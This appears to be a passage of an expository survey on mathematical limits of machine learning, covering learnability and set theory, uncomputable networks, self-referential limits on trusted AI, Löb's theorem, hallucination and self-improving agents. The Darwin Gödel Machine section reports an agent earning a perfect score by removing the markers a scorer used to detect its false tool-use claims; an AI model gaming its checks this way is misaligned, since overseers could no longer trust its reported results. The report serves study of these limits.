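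### Learning and the continuum hypothesis

For a more general kind of learning, no such test exists. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) study a task called "estimating the maximum", or EMX, in *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC*. The learner receives a random sample from an unknown probability distribution and must choose, from a given family of sets, one whose probability is close to the highest in the family. For example, a website might use data on its past visitors to pick the advertisement that would interest the most future visitors.

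In the problematic case, the family consists of all finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1. The source can produce only countably many different numbers (they could all be listed), so some finite set always contains nearly all the probability. But the learner can't rely on returning only its sample and must include numbers it has never received. For example, if a million numbers are equally likely, 100 examples cover at most 0.01 per cent of the probability.

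This is easy if the source produces only whole numbers. The learner returns every number from 0 up to the largest of its n examples. A new number falls outside this set only if it is larger than all the examples, and by symmetry the probability of that is at most 1/(n + 1). The same method works for any set whose members we can list, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list contains all the numbers between 0 and 1.

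Set theorists call the size of this larger infinite set the continuum. They write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger infinite size, then ℵ₂ and so on. The continuum hypothesis is that the continuum equals ℵ₁. If this is true, we can put the numbers between 0 and 1 in an order, unrelated to their usual one, in which only countably many numbers come before any given number. For each number, we then choose a list of the numbers before it.

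Any finite set of numbers can now be compressed to two of its members: x, the last member in the new order, and y, the member furthest down x's list. From these two alone, we can reconstruct a finite set that contains the original set, by taking x and every number on its list up to and including y. An EMX learner does this for every pair in its sample and returns all the numbers it gets. Among any n + 1 numbers, at most two are missing from the set the learner would build from the other n, so a new number falls outside the learner's set with probability at most 2/(n + 1).

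Three numbers are enough if the continuum is ℵ₂, and four are enough if it is ℵ₃. If it is larger than ℵₖ for every whole number k, no fixed number is enough, and learning is impossible too, because a successful learner would provide a way to compress. Suppose a learner needs 10 examples to capture two thirds of the probability, and we make any 16 numbers equally likely. If the learner returned none of the 16 outside its sample, it would capture at most 10/16, which is less than two thirds. So at least one of the 16 can be recovered from 10 of the others, and we can leave it out.

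Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, and later work showed that it also can't determine whether the continuum is larger than every ℵₖ. ZFC therefore can't settle whether this family is EMX learnable. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that EMX learning has no counterpart to the VC dimension, because finitely many points and hypotheses are enough to show that a VC dimension is at least d, and no quantity that can be checked in this finite way can depend on the size of the continuum. They accept that their example may not arise in practice.

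### Functions that no computer could run

The EMX learner is a function only in the set-theoretic sense, which allows any pairing of samples with answers. The axiom of choice guarantees that the new order and the lists exist but gives no way to find them.

*Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hart, 2019) proves that no EMX learner for this family is Borel measurable, whatever the size of the continuum. The Borel measurable functions include all continuous functions and every function built from them by repeatedly taking limits. Any learner that a computer could run on the digits of its examples is Borel measurable.

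The simplest case is a continuous rule that compresses a set by leaving out one number. It can't switch from leaving out the largest number to leaving out the second largest without a jump, so it must always leave out the number in the same position. If that number is the largest, then infinitely many sets that differ only in their largest number compress to the same remaining numbers, and no finite set contains all the numbers left out. Hart suggests that Ben-David and colleagues should have concluded that "EMX-learning is impossible". He adds that the advertising example would work equally well with rational numbers, which have a simple compression scheme because we can list them.

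In *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, Taylor (2019) agrees that the result is less worrying than it looks, because the learner uses only an ordering of the interval that nobody can describe. Taylor proposes requiring learners to be algorithms, or allowing only countably many possible inputs. Either change rules out this example, although Taylor notes that more contrived ones remain. Ben-David and colleagues later traced the problem to a definition that requires a learning function rather than a learning algorithm.

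### Learners that are algorithms

In 2020, Sushant Agarwal and colleagues introduced a version of PAC learning in which the learner must be an algorithm. Some classes that are PAC learnable in the usual sense are not learnable in this version. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes one of their examples, a class with one set of whole numbers for each program. The set for program i contains 2i, and also 2i + 1 if program i stops when given its own number.

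The VC dimension of this class is 1, so it is PAC learnable, but no algorithm can learn it. If one could, we could give it a sample in which every example is the number 2i, labelled "in the set". To be right about 2i, the algorithm must return the set for program i, because no other set in the class contains 2i. We could then find out whether program i stops by checking whether the returned set contains 2i + 1. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

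This argument requires the learner to return a set from the class. If it may also return other sets, it can choose whichever set of at most two numbers fits the sample best, and learning is easy again. Sterkenburg proves that this freedom isn't always enough. There is a PAC learnable class whose members an algorithm can recognise from their descriptions, but which no algorithm can learn, even one that can return hypotheses from outside the class.

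Sterkenburg also gives an exact condition for learning with hypotheses from the class when an algorithm must be able to calculate how many examples are enough. The VC dimension must be finite, and some algorithm must be able to find a hypothesis in the class that makes the fewest errors on any given sample. Upper limits and intervals both meet this condition.

### Deciding whether a class is learnable

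A class of hypotheses is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, but we may be unable to tell whether a given class meets even this simple criterion. For any program p, consider the hypotheses that label finitely many whole numbers "yes", all of them numbers n for which p is still running after n steps. If p stops after s steps, these hypotheses include every possible labeling of s numbers, so the VC dimension is s. If p never stops, the VC dimension is infinite. An algorithm that decided whether such classes are PAC learnable would therefore solve the halting problem. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) uses classes built on this principle to prove that no algorithm decides PAC learnability in general.

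Caro also constructs a class from any formal system F. All pairs of F's theorems are numbered, and a hypothesis can output "yes" on n only if one theorem in the nth pair is the negation of the other. If F is consistent, there are no such pairs, so the only hypothesis is the one that always outputs "no", and learning the class takes no examples. If F is inconsistent, it proves every statement, and the class has infinite VC dimension. The class is therefore PAC learnable if and only if F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system such as ZFC cannot prove that its own class is learnable.

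Sterkenburg uses Rice's theorem to extend the undecidability to any definition of learnability that some computable classes meet and others don't. If what ZFC proves about arithmetic is true, there are therefore infinitely many classes whose learnability it can neither prove nor disprove. So some unprovability remains even when learners must be algorithms. But Caro's example is less puzzling than the EMX one, because anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent knows that Caro's class is learnable, whereas mathematicians don't agree on the size of the continuum.

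Like Rice's theorem, these results are about all classes at once, so the VC dimension of a particular class, such as upper limits or intervals, can still be easy to find.

### From short texts to long ones

PAC learning assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, but people often want a model to handle longer inputs than it was trained on. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study how long the training texts must be to guarantee correct answers on texts of every length.

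They study programs in C-RASP, a small language for counting symbols. A C-RASP program can count the symbols with some property that have appeared so far, and compare such counts. For example, it can check whether brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end. C-RASP programs recognise the same sets of texts as transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length inside attention and is fixed elsewhere.

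Suppose we know that some C-RASP program of at most s symbols gives the correct answer for every text, and we have the correct answers for all texts of up to N tokens. If N is large enough, all programs of at most s symbols that fit these answers also agree on longer texts. Such an N exists for every s, because there are finitely many programs of at most s symbols and any two that disagree do so on some text of finite length.

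Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient N from s. If one could, we could find out whether a program accepts any text by running it on every text of up to N tokens. If the program rejected all of these, it would agree on them with a program that rejects everything. Because N is sufficient, it would then reject all longer texts too. But this emptiness problem is undecidable for C-RASP, as it is for the transformers in the previous section, because counts of symbols can encode equations in whole numbers.

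The hard part of the encoding is multiplication. The text aaa bbb c BBB C bbb c BBB C represents 3 × 2 = 6, with three a's, two c's and six b's. The program checks that the symbols come in the right order, that at every c the b's outnumber the B's by the number of a's, and that at every C there are as many b's as B's.

The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of s, as the Busy Beaver numbers do, though people might still prove a bound for a particular s. The proof needs only programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. Chen, Ma and Li found computable bounds for one-layer transformers in 2025. A learner that always chooses the smallest program that fits its data will eventually be right, but as with Gold's learning in the limit, it may be unable to determine when that has happened.

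Real transformers also have fixed precision inside attention, and for these Yang and colleagues give a computable bound on how long the training texts must be. The bound is exponential in the size of the transformer, and this length is needed in the worst case. For example, a small transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the texts that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. No text shorter than 2ᵖ tokens distinguishes it from a transformer that rejects everything. With 16 bits, the training texts would need to be at least 65,536 tokens long, and with 32 bits, more than 4 billion.

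Yang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why transformers often fail on longer inputs than they trained on. They cite a 2021 experiment in which models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones, although training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60-digit ones. The theorems explain such failures only loosely, because they concern the hardest programs of a given size and do not imply that addition is one of these. They do show that a learner can be right on every short text and still fail on longer ones.

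### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

For any continuous function, some neural network approximates it as closely as we like over a bounded range of inputs. This doesn't mean that a training algorithm can find that network, though people often cite the result to explain why neural networks succeed.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, consider the task of reconstructing an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as medical scanners often do. Many images fit the measurements, so a standard approach is to look for one that both fits well and has a small sum of absolute values, which favours images with many zeros. Networks that give this solution for the sample measurements always exist. But for some classes of these problems, all of the following are true:

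- no algorithm, even a randomised one, can produce a network accurate to three digits with a probability above 1/2;
- an algorithm can produce one accurate to two digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough;
- an algorithm can produce one accurate to one digit from a single training example.

The same holds when three, two and one are replaced by K, K − 1 and K − 2, for any larger number K. The journal version, *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, reports training two kinds of network on small problems of this type, using 8,000 examples. For K = 3, the errors were about 0.003, so the networks were accurate to two digits but not three. Making the data about a million times more precise did not reduce the errors.

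This depends on the assumption that the algorithm receives its data only approximately: it can read any finite number of digits before it answers. For example, suppose the task is to make |x| + |y| as small as possible while x + ay = 1, for a given positive number a. The solution is x = 1 and y = 0 if a is below 1, and x = 0 and y = 1/a if a is above 1. If every digit the algorithm reads is consistent with a = 1, then whenever it stops reading, a could still be slightly above or below 1. The two possible solutions are about 1.4 apart, so the algorithm's answer must be off by at least about 0.7 in one of the two cases.

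A more powerful computer would not help. Colbrook and colleagues point out that their theorem holds even for machines that can solve the halting problem. The obstacle is that the algorithm lacks information about its input. If someone supplied *a* as an exact fraction, the algorithm could compare it with 1. In Turing's theorem, by contrast, the machine has the complete input and still cannot work out the answer.

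*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves a similar result for classification. Its examples lie along a line and alternate between two labels, with every second example shifted slightly to one side. A small network can label every example correctly using only this shift. Without the shift, and with enough examples, every network of that size is wrong by at least 1/2 on some example. An algorithm with approximate data can't distinguish a tiny shift from none, so in one of the two cases its answer is off by about 1/4 or more.

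The same construction explains why accurate networks can be unstable. Removing the tiny shift can change the network's answer without changing the correct label. A network that used the position along the line would be stable, but it would need more units as the number of points grew. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that, for some problems, no amount of training data can make a network of fixed size both accurate and stable.

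Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, consider a ReLU network with only three inputs and three hidden units. They prove that no algorithm can approximate the best weights for every set of 14 or more examples, even with an error of nearly 4. So even if a training method always converges to the best weights, no program can tell in every case when it has come close. But very different weights can give equally good networks, and Lee and colleagues note that the theorem does not rule out approximating the function that the best network computes.

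### What this means for training

Users of an algorithm rarely need the exact optimum. In the example with x and y, suppose a is 1.0000001 and the algorithm returns x = 1, y = 0. This is far from the true solution, but |x| + |y| is only about a ten-millionth larger than the minimum. The answer is just as good for many purposes, but it might not be for a medical image, because two very different images could score almost equally well and only one of them show a tumour.

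The importance of the theorem on image reconstruction also depends on K. A limit at the sixth digit would be harmless, but a limit at the first could be serious. The theorem guarantees that problems of each kind exist but doesn't determine which kind a particular scanner has to solve. Colbrook and colleagues also show that, under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging, an algorithm can compute provably stable networks whose number of layers grows only in proportion to the number of correct digits.

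Colbrook and colleagues present their theorems as contributions to Smale's 18th problem, as do Bastounis and colleagues. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) places its results in the same programme. The mathematician Stephen Smale posed the problem in 1998, as the last in a list for the twenty-first century: "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" He argued that models of computation suited to the question should allow for approximate inputs and rounding.

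The question is too broad for any single theorem to settle. The results on approximate input identify one limit, but it also applies to people, who would lack the same information if they had to find the exact optimum from the same measurements.

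## Whether an intelligent system can be always right and known to be so

In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was answering an argument against intelligent machines. The argument starts from the fact that, for some formal systems, no algorithm can determine for every formula whether the system proves it, so a machine built for this task must sometimes fail to answer. A mathematician, the argument goes, would keep looking for new methods of proof and ought eventually to settle any formula.

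Turing thought this comparison unfair. Mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, and people forgive them. If a machine is also allowed to make mistakes, the theorems imply nothing about how intelligent it can be. For example, a machine could call every formula unprovable until it found a proof, and then correct itself. It would change its answer at most once per formula and always end up right. As with learning in the limit, nobody could tell when an answer of "unprovable" was final.

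### Intelligent mistakes

In a 1948 report, Turing gave an example of a mistake that comes from intelligence. The young Carl Friedrich Gauss is supposed to have found the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 immediately, by using the fact that the numbers are equally spaced. If a teacher then set 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 199, with numbers spaced 11 apart except that the ninth was 112 instead of 111, Gauss might not notice the altered number and answer 1,887 instead of 1,888. Less intelligent children, adding one number at a time, would be unlikely to make this mistake.

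Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, returned to what he called the mathematical objection. For any machine, one can describe a second machine such that the first cannot correctly answer whether the second will ever say "yes" to anything. People who know this can tell that any definite answer from the first machine is wrong. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them at once. He also separated errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, such as when a program follows its instructions perfectly but prints "0 = 1".

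Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, accepted that every machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. He believed that mathematicians make mistakes because they sometimes hit on entirely new methods, and noted that the most reliable people rarely find such methods.

That is an observation about people, and Turing did not prove it. The theorems show that an infallible machine must sometimes give no answer, but such a machine could still be very capable. Turing also didn't prove that mistakes help, and a machine that answers by tossing a coin makes many mistakes without being intelligent. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* correctly objects that the incompleteness results still hold for machines that make random errors. If a machine were right more than half the time on every question, we could always find the right answer by calculating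 which answer it gives more often, and the results rule this out. But Turing did not claim that mistakes would let a machine settle every formula.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which they first posted in 2025, prove a theorem close to Turing's remark. They consider AI systems that either answer a question or say "don't know", and define three properties:

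- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
- It is trusted by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- It is human-level if, whenever a person can prove the answer to a question, the system has some chance of answering it.

The theorem is that no system has all three properties. In the simplest case, a system A always responds in finite time and gives the same response whenever it receives the same question. The question is whether a given program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a "Gödel program" G that runs A on the question of whether G itself always stops, and then does the opposite of what A answers. (A standard technique gives a program access to its own text.)

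| A's answer about G | What G does | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|
| "always stops" | runs forever | no |
| "does not always stop" | stops | no |
| "don't know" | stops | A has made no claim |

If A is accurate, it must output "don't know" when asked whether G always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can work this out and conclude that G does always stop. They have then proved something that A cannot determine, so A is not human-level.

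The full proof also covers systems that act randomly or sometimes run forever. Here G receives a program P and a record of a run of A. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always stops, G runs P on the same input and puts "not" in front of the result. Otherwise, G returns 0. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that always stop. But if A could certify G, then G, given its own text and the record of that run, would keep running itself on the same input and never stop, making the certification false. An accurate A therefore has no chance of certifying G.

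Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to the semantic properties that Rice's theorem covers, under some conditions on A. For example, a program could be written to do harm exactly when A certifies it as harmless. If A is accurate, it can't certify the program, so the program never does harm.

### Time limits and probabilities

The theorem doesn't depend on programs that could run forever, because a similar result holds for any fixed limit of T steps. A program runs A on the question of whether the program itself will still be running after T steps. It stops if A answers yes and loops forever otherwise. If A is accurate, the program cannot stop within T steps, because it stops only after A has answered yes. But if A answered yes more than a few steps before the limit, the program would stop in time and the answer would be false. So A must either take nearly T steps or answer "don't know".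 If T is 10¹⁸ and A runs at a billion steps per second, T steps take about 32 years, whereas someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running.

Another version allows for some error. Suppose A always stops, and answers "stops" about a certain program with probability p. Panigrahy and Sharan call A calibrated if, whenever p is above 0, the program's actual chance of stopping is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for the answer "does not stop". They construct a program that estimates p by running A many times on the question about itself. The program loops forever if the estimate is above 1/2 and stops if it is below. If A answers "stops" 70 per cent of the time, for example, the program stops at most 1 per cent of the time. Every value of p above 0 leads to a similar mismatch, so a calibrated A never answers "stops", although the program then stops at least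 99 per cent of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains, but their definition would also let it answer "does not stop" about a quarter of the time.

This standard is stricter than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance. Calibration in this sense is an average over many predictions, so one program designed to contradict a system would barely affect it.

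### What the theorem depends on

All these questions concern programs that contain the system and do the opposite of what it predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call a general-purpose AI system on questions about themselves may not be implausible. But engineers would rarely have a reason to write one that then contradicts the system's prediction.

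People also have an advantage in this comparison, because they are allowed to assume that A is accurate. Their proof depends on this assumption. If A answered that G always stops, G would run forever, and the people who trusted A would have "proved" something false. Their trust does not change what A can do. If nobody trusted A, A would still answer "don't know" and G would still stop, but nobody would have this proof.

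The same argument applies to a person. Suppose Alice never gives a false answer, and we ask her, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she has to decline. Anyone who trusts her can then conclude that the right answer is no. By definition, a human-level system must match every person on every question, so Alice isn't human-level either. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that people have an ability machines lack. Panigrahy and Sharan don't present it as such evidence, and they distance their result from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that minds are not machines.

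Developers could extend A so that it recognises G and answers correctly. But the extended system has its own Gödel program, and people who trust the extended system can again answer a question that it can't.

### Why a system cannot assume its own accuracy

Giving A the premise that people use, that A is accurate, could make that premise false. A could follow their proof and answer that G always stops, and G would then run forever.

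Löb's theorem explains the difficulty more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Leon Henkin, inspired by Gödel's theorems, asked in 1952 about sentences that, unlike Gödel's, assert their own provability. Martin Löb answered him in 1955 by proving a theorem about any formal system F that contains Peano arithmetic and any sentence P. If F proves "if F proves P, then P", then F proves P.

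To see why, suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P". Let F* be F with the added axiom that P is false. F* then proves that F does not prove P. But if F does not prove P, adding the negation of P to F cannot cause a contradiction. This reasoning can be formalized in F*, so F* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F* must then be inconsistent, which means that F proves P.

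By Löb's theorem, a formal system F can prove "if F proves P, then P is true" only if F already proves P. If F is sound, we can safely add the axiom that everything F proves is true. The resulting system is stronger, but the axiom covers only what F proves, not what the stronger system proves. If we instead add an axiom saying that everything the enlarged system proves is true, Löb's theorem implies that the enlarged system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

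*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that Löb's theorem also holds for what an agent knows, if that knowledge obeys rules similar to those for provability. This matters for machines that can rewrite their own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that tries to verify that it will still reason correctly after a change, although it can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. It also describes constructions in which each agent in an endless series can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and the agents' reasoning power never falls below a set level. Löb's theorem also doesn't rule out narrower proofs, like the earlier one that every version of a self-modifying program is safe.

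### Different wordings of the same problem

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) find a similar choice between error and abstention in simple arithmetic. They say an AI reasons consistently if it always responds and never gets one wording of a problem right but an equivalent wording wrong. It may be allowed to say "I don't know" to some wordings.

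One of their examples is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to choose how long each treatment should last to minimize the total time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the patient should receive only the second treatment, for two seconds. In general, the faster treatment alone is best, but if the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same time.

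A wording can describe a rate by giving a program that calculates it to any desired precision, an idea from Turing's 1936 paper. Many programs can describe the same number, just as 0.999… and 1 are two ways of writing one number. Suppose the first rate is 1/2 and the second is 1/2, slightly more, or slightly less. If each problem has only one permitted wording, some program answers all of them correctly. It recognises the one wording for equal rates and gives any valid answer. For every other wording, it calculates both rates more and more precisely until it finds which is larger.

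If all wordings are permitted, an AI that always gives an answer must answer some of them wrongly. We can describe the second rate by a program that runs the AI on this same question. The program gives the rate as 1/2 until the AI answers. It then makes the rate slightly higher if the AI favours the first treatment, or slightly lower if the AI favours the second, so the answer is wrong either way. The change is small enough not to conflict with the approximations the program has already given. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that the AI fails on some wording at most 3,300 characters longer than its own code, if the programs are in MATLAB.

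The previous section's results on approximate input relied on an algorithm reading only finitely many digits of a number. Here the AI receives the complete program that produces the digits, and it still can't always determine whether two rates are equal.

An AI can avoid these mistakes by giving up. It compares the rates for a set number of minutes, answers if it finds a difference, and otherwise says "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem that has only one solution, however the problem is worded. If the rates are equal, it always says "I don't know", even though any division of the dose would be right.

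Bastounis and colleagues define the "I don't know" function of such an AI as 1 for the questions it eventually answers and 0 for those on which it always abstains. In this example no algorithm can compute the function, because such an algorithm would have to recognise every description of equal rates. But an algorithm can list the questions with value 1, just as one can list the programs that stop. So the AI can't determine in advance which questions to give up on, and has to try them first.

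Sometimes an answer is right but has no proof. Suppose the program for the second rate searches for a proof in ZFC that a particular answer is right. If it finds one, it changes the rate slightly to make that answer wrong. If ZFC is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the rates are equal and every division is right, but ZFC does not prove any particular division right.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that any AI with human-like intelligence must make mistakes unless it can say "I don't know". They argue that such an AI must be able to pass as human in conversation, and that this requires consistent reasoning. But people do not reason consistently in this technical sense. Nobody could reliably answer a dosage question that contains an arbitrarily long program. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of an arbitrarily long number,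 but predicting what a long program does is much harder. To pass as human, an AI needs to handle ordinary rewordings, such as a question about whether Lisa or John is taller with the names reversed, but the theorem does not imply that it must fail on those.

They also write that an AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers, but they prove only that no method of checking the AI's answers is right with a probability above 1/2 on every wording. A checker could still be right about 99.9 per cent of the questions people actually ask.

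### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. Karpowicz (2025) describes several arguments that this is inevitable in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers. They prove that models cannot learn all computable functions, and conclude that models will inevitably hallucinate. The simplest way to find a function that a model gets wrong is to define the "truth" as something other than what the model answers, as Legg did with predictors. Bastounis and colleagues argue more directly that a chatbot that answers every question about whether a program stops must sometimes be wrong, because the halting problem is undecidable.

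These arguments depend on the model having to answer. By Xu and colleagues' definition, even "I don't know" is a hallucination if the function gives a different answer, though it isn't one in the ordinary sense. A program that answers only from a table of a thousand checked facts, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates in that sense, but it isn't very useful. A model can also abstain on only part of a question. In Karpowicz's example, a model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended. It could truthfully report the negotiations and say it doesn't know the outcome.

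Diagonal arguments, which construct a case to contradict each model, also can't be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong. A model that is wrong only on questions longer than a million words is wrong on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. Karpowicz reports that Suzuki and colleagues show that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough.

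Statistical arguments are more relevant to everyday mistakes. Karpowicz reports a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If that fraction is 10 per cent, at least 10 per cent of the model's factual statements will be hallucinations. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A model trained to say "I don't know" instead of guessing need not be calibrated in this sense, so the bound does not make its hallucinations inevitable.

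Karpowicz's own theorem concerns how a model combines information from its components. When all of them contest the same fact, no method of combining their reports can meet four conditions:

- it reports what they know truthfully;
- it adds no confidence beyond what they supply;
- it keeps every relevant component contributing;
- it gives the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz stresses that an overconfident answer can still be true. He proposes checking whether an answer follows from a given body of evidence. In some cases, an algorithm can do this without examining the model. An answer that passes this check can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

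## How systems perform well without a proof about themselves

People rely on many systems that nobody has proved correct, including some that rewrite their own code. Computer scientists have designed a self-improving program that requires a proof before every change, and have built others that make changes first and test the results afterward.

### Proving an improvement and testing one

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes it as a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and what its designers know about its surroundings. It also has a utility function, which measures its success, for example by the total reward it can expect in future. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks while another, the proof searcher,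 goes through possible proofs.

The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to a new program now would bring more utility than continuing to search. Suppose one rewrite would fix the utility permanently at 12, but the machine would soon find another that raises it to 20 if it kept searching. Switching now is worse than waiting, so if the axioms are true, the machine can't prove that it should switch. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he adds that this holds even for a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher.

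The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite its code. Some useful rewrites may have no proof from the axioms, and others may have proofs too long to find. If it finds no proof, the machine keeps running its original code. Löb's theorem adds a difficulty if the new program would also act on whatever it proves, because the machine can't assume in general that what the new program proves is true.

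Jenny Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) they replaced the proof with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with code that lets it edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, and each edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests each new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores, but it sometimes picks weaker ones because a change that doesn't help at once may make a later improvement possible.

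| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a change | a proof that it increases utility | scores on programming problems |
| What can change | all of the machine's code | the agent's code, but not the language model or the rules for choosing parents |
| What the evidence guarantees | the change is optimal if the axioms are true | the agent got that score on those problems |

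After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs and feature requests, while the original agent solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when the original agent made all the changes, and when they kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

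Picking the best of many scores exaggerates progress, but not by this much. If 80 new agents were all as good as the original and each tried 200 problems, the highest score would still be about 27 per cent by chance.

A more serious problem is that an agent can raise its score without getting better. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to stop falsely claiming that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these claims. A proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have proved that removing the markers was an improvement.

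Later systems still rely on tests but use them differently. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, judges an agent by the results of all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that a system with the true value of this measure could, under certain assumptions, do what a Gödel machine does. Real systems can only estimate the value from tests. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the language model, an agent found this way solved 57 per cent of the tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench, as many as the best agents designed by people.

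The Darwin Gödel Machine builds each new agent with a partly fixed procedure. *Hyperagents* (2026) introduces a version that can also edit the procedure it uses to propose changes, and extends the method beyond programming. This gives the system more ways to improve, but it still needs a way to measure whether a change helped.

### What 3,000 successful tests show

Suppose a finished system passes all of 3,000 independent tests on inputs drawn at random from the cases it will meet in use. If it failed in 1 case in 1,000, the probability of passing them all would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make that probability even lower. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. We used the same calculation earlier to show that 59 examples are enough to learn a temperature limit with an error of at most 5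 per cent.

If a system fails in at least 1 case in 1,000, a series of 3,000 tests will produce at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is a property of the method, not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on what we knew about it before the tests.

The probability of n successes in a row at a failure rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, we need about 3/p tests without a failure. That is 3 million tests for a rate of one in a million and 3 billion for one in a billion. Aviation regulators use one in a billion per flight hour as a guideline for failures that would cause a crash. Establishing that rate by testing alone would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous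 flight without such a failure.

One failure in 3,000 tests raises the 95 per cent limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new system, and the earlier tests no longer count in full. A pass is also weaker evidence if the developers keep making new versions until one passes. Among 20 unrelated versions that each fail in 1 case in 1,000, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets through 3,000 tests without a failure.

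Like a PAC guarantee, this limit holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the tests. Suppose a driving system always fails in snow and never otherwise, and each test case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of involving snow. There is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 3,000 tests does. The conclusion that the system fails in fewer than 1 case in 1,000 would be true for that mixture of cases. But if the owners move the system to a place where one case in five involves snow, it will fail 20 per cent of the time.

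An attacker can deliberately change the mixture of inputs. Suppose a chatbot reveals a password in response to only one sentence in a trillion. Its failure rate on randomly chosen sentences is one in a trillion, and random tests will almost certainly miss the failure, but an attacker who discovers the sentence can send it every time. A proof of local robustness covers every input within its range, including any that an attacker chooses from that range.

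### Probabilities for statements that nobody has proved

Testing many cases can also make a mathematical statement more believable, but ordinary probability theory is not designed for this. It gives every logical consequence of the axioms a probability of 1, as if we already knew all the theorems. For example, a long enough calculation would show whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. Until someone does that calculation, 10 per cent seems a sensible probability that it is.

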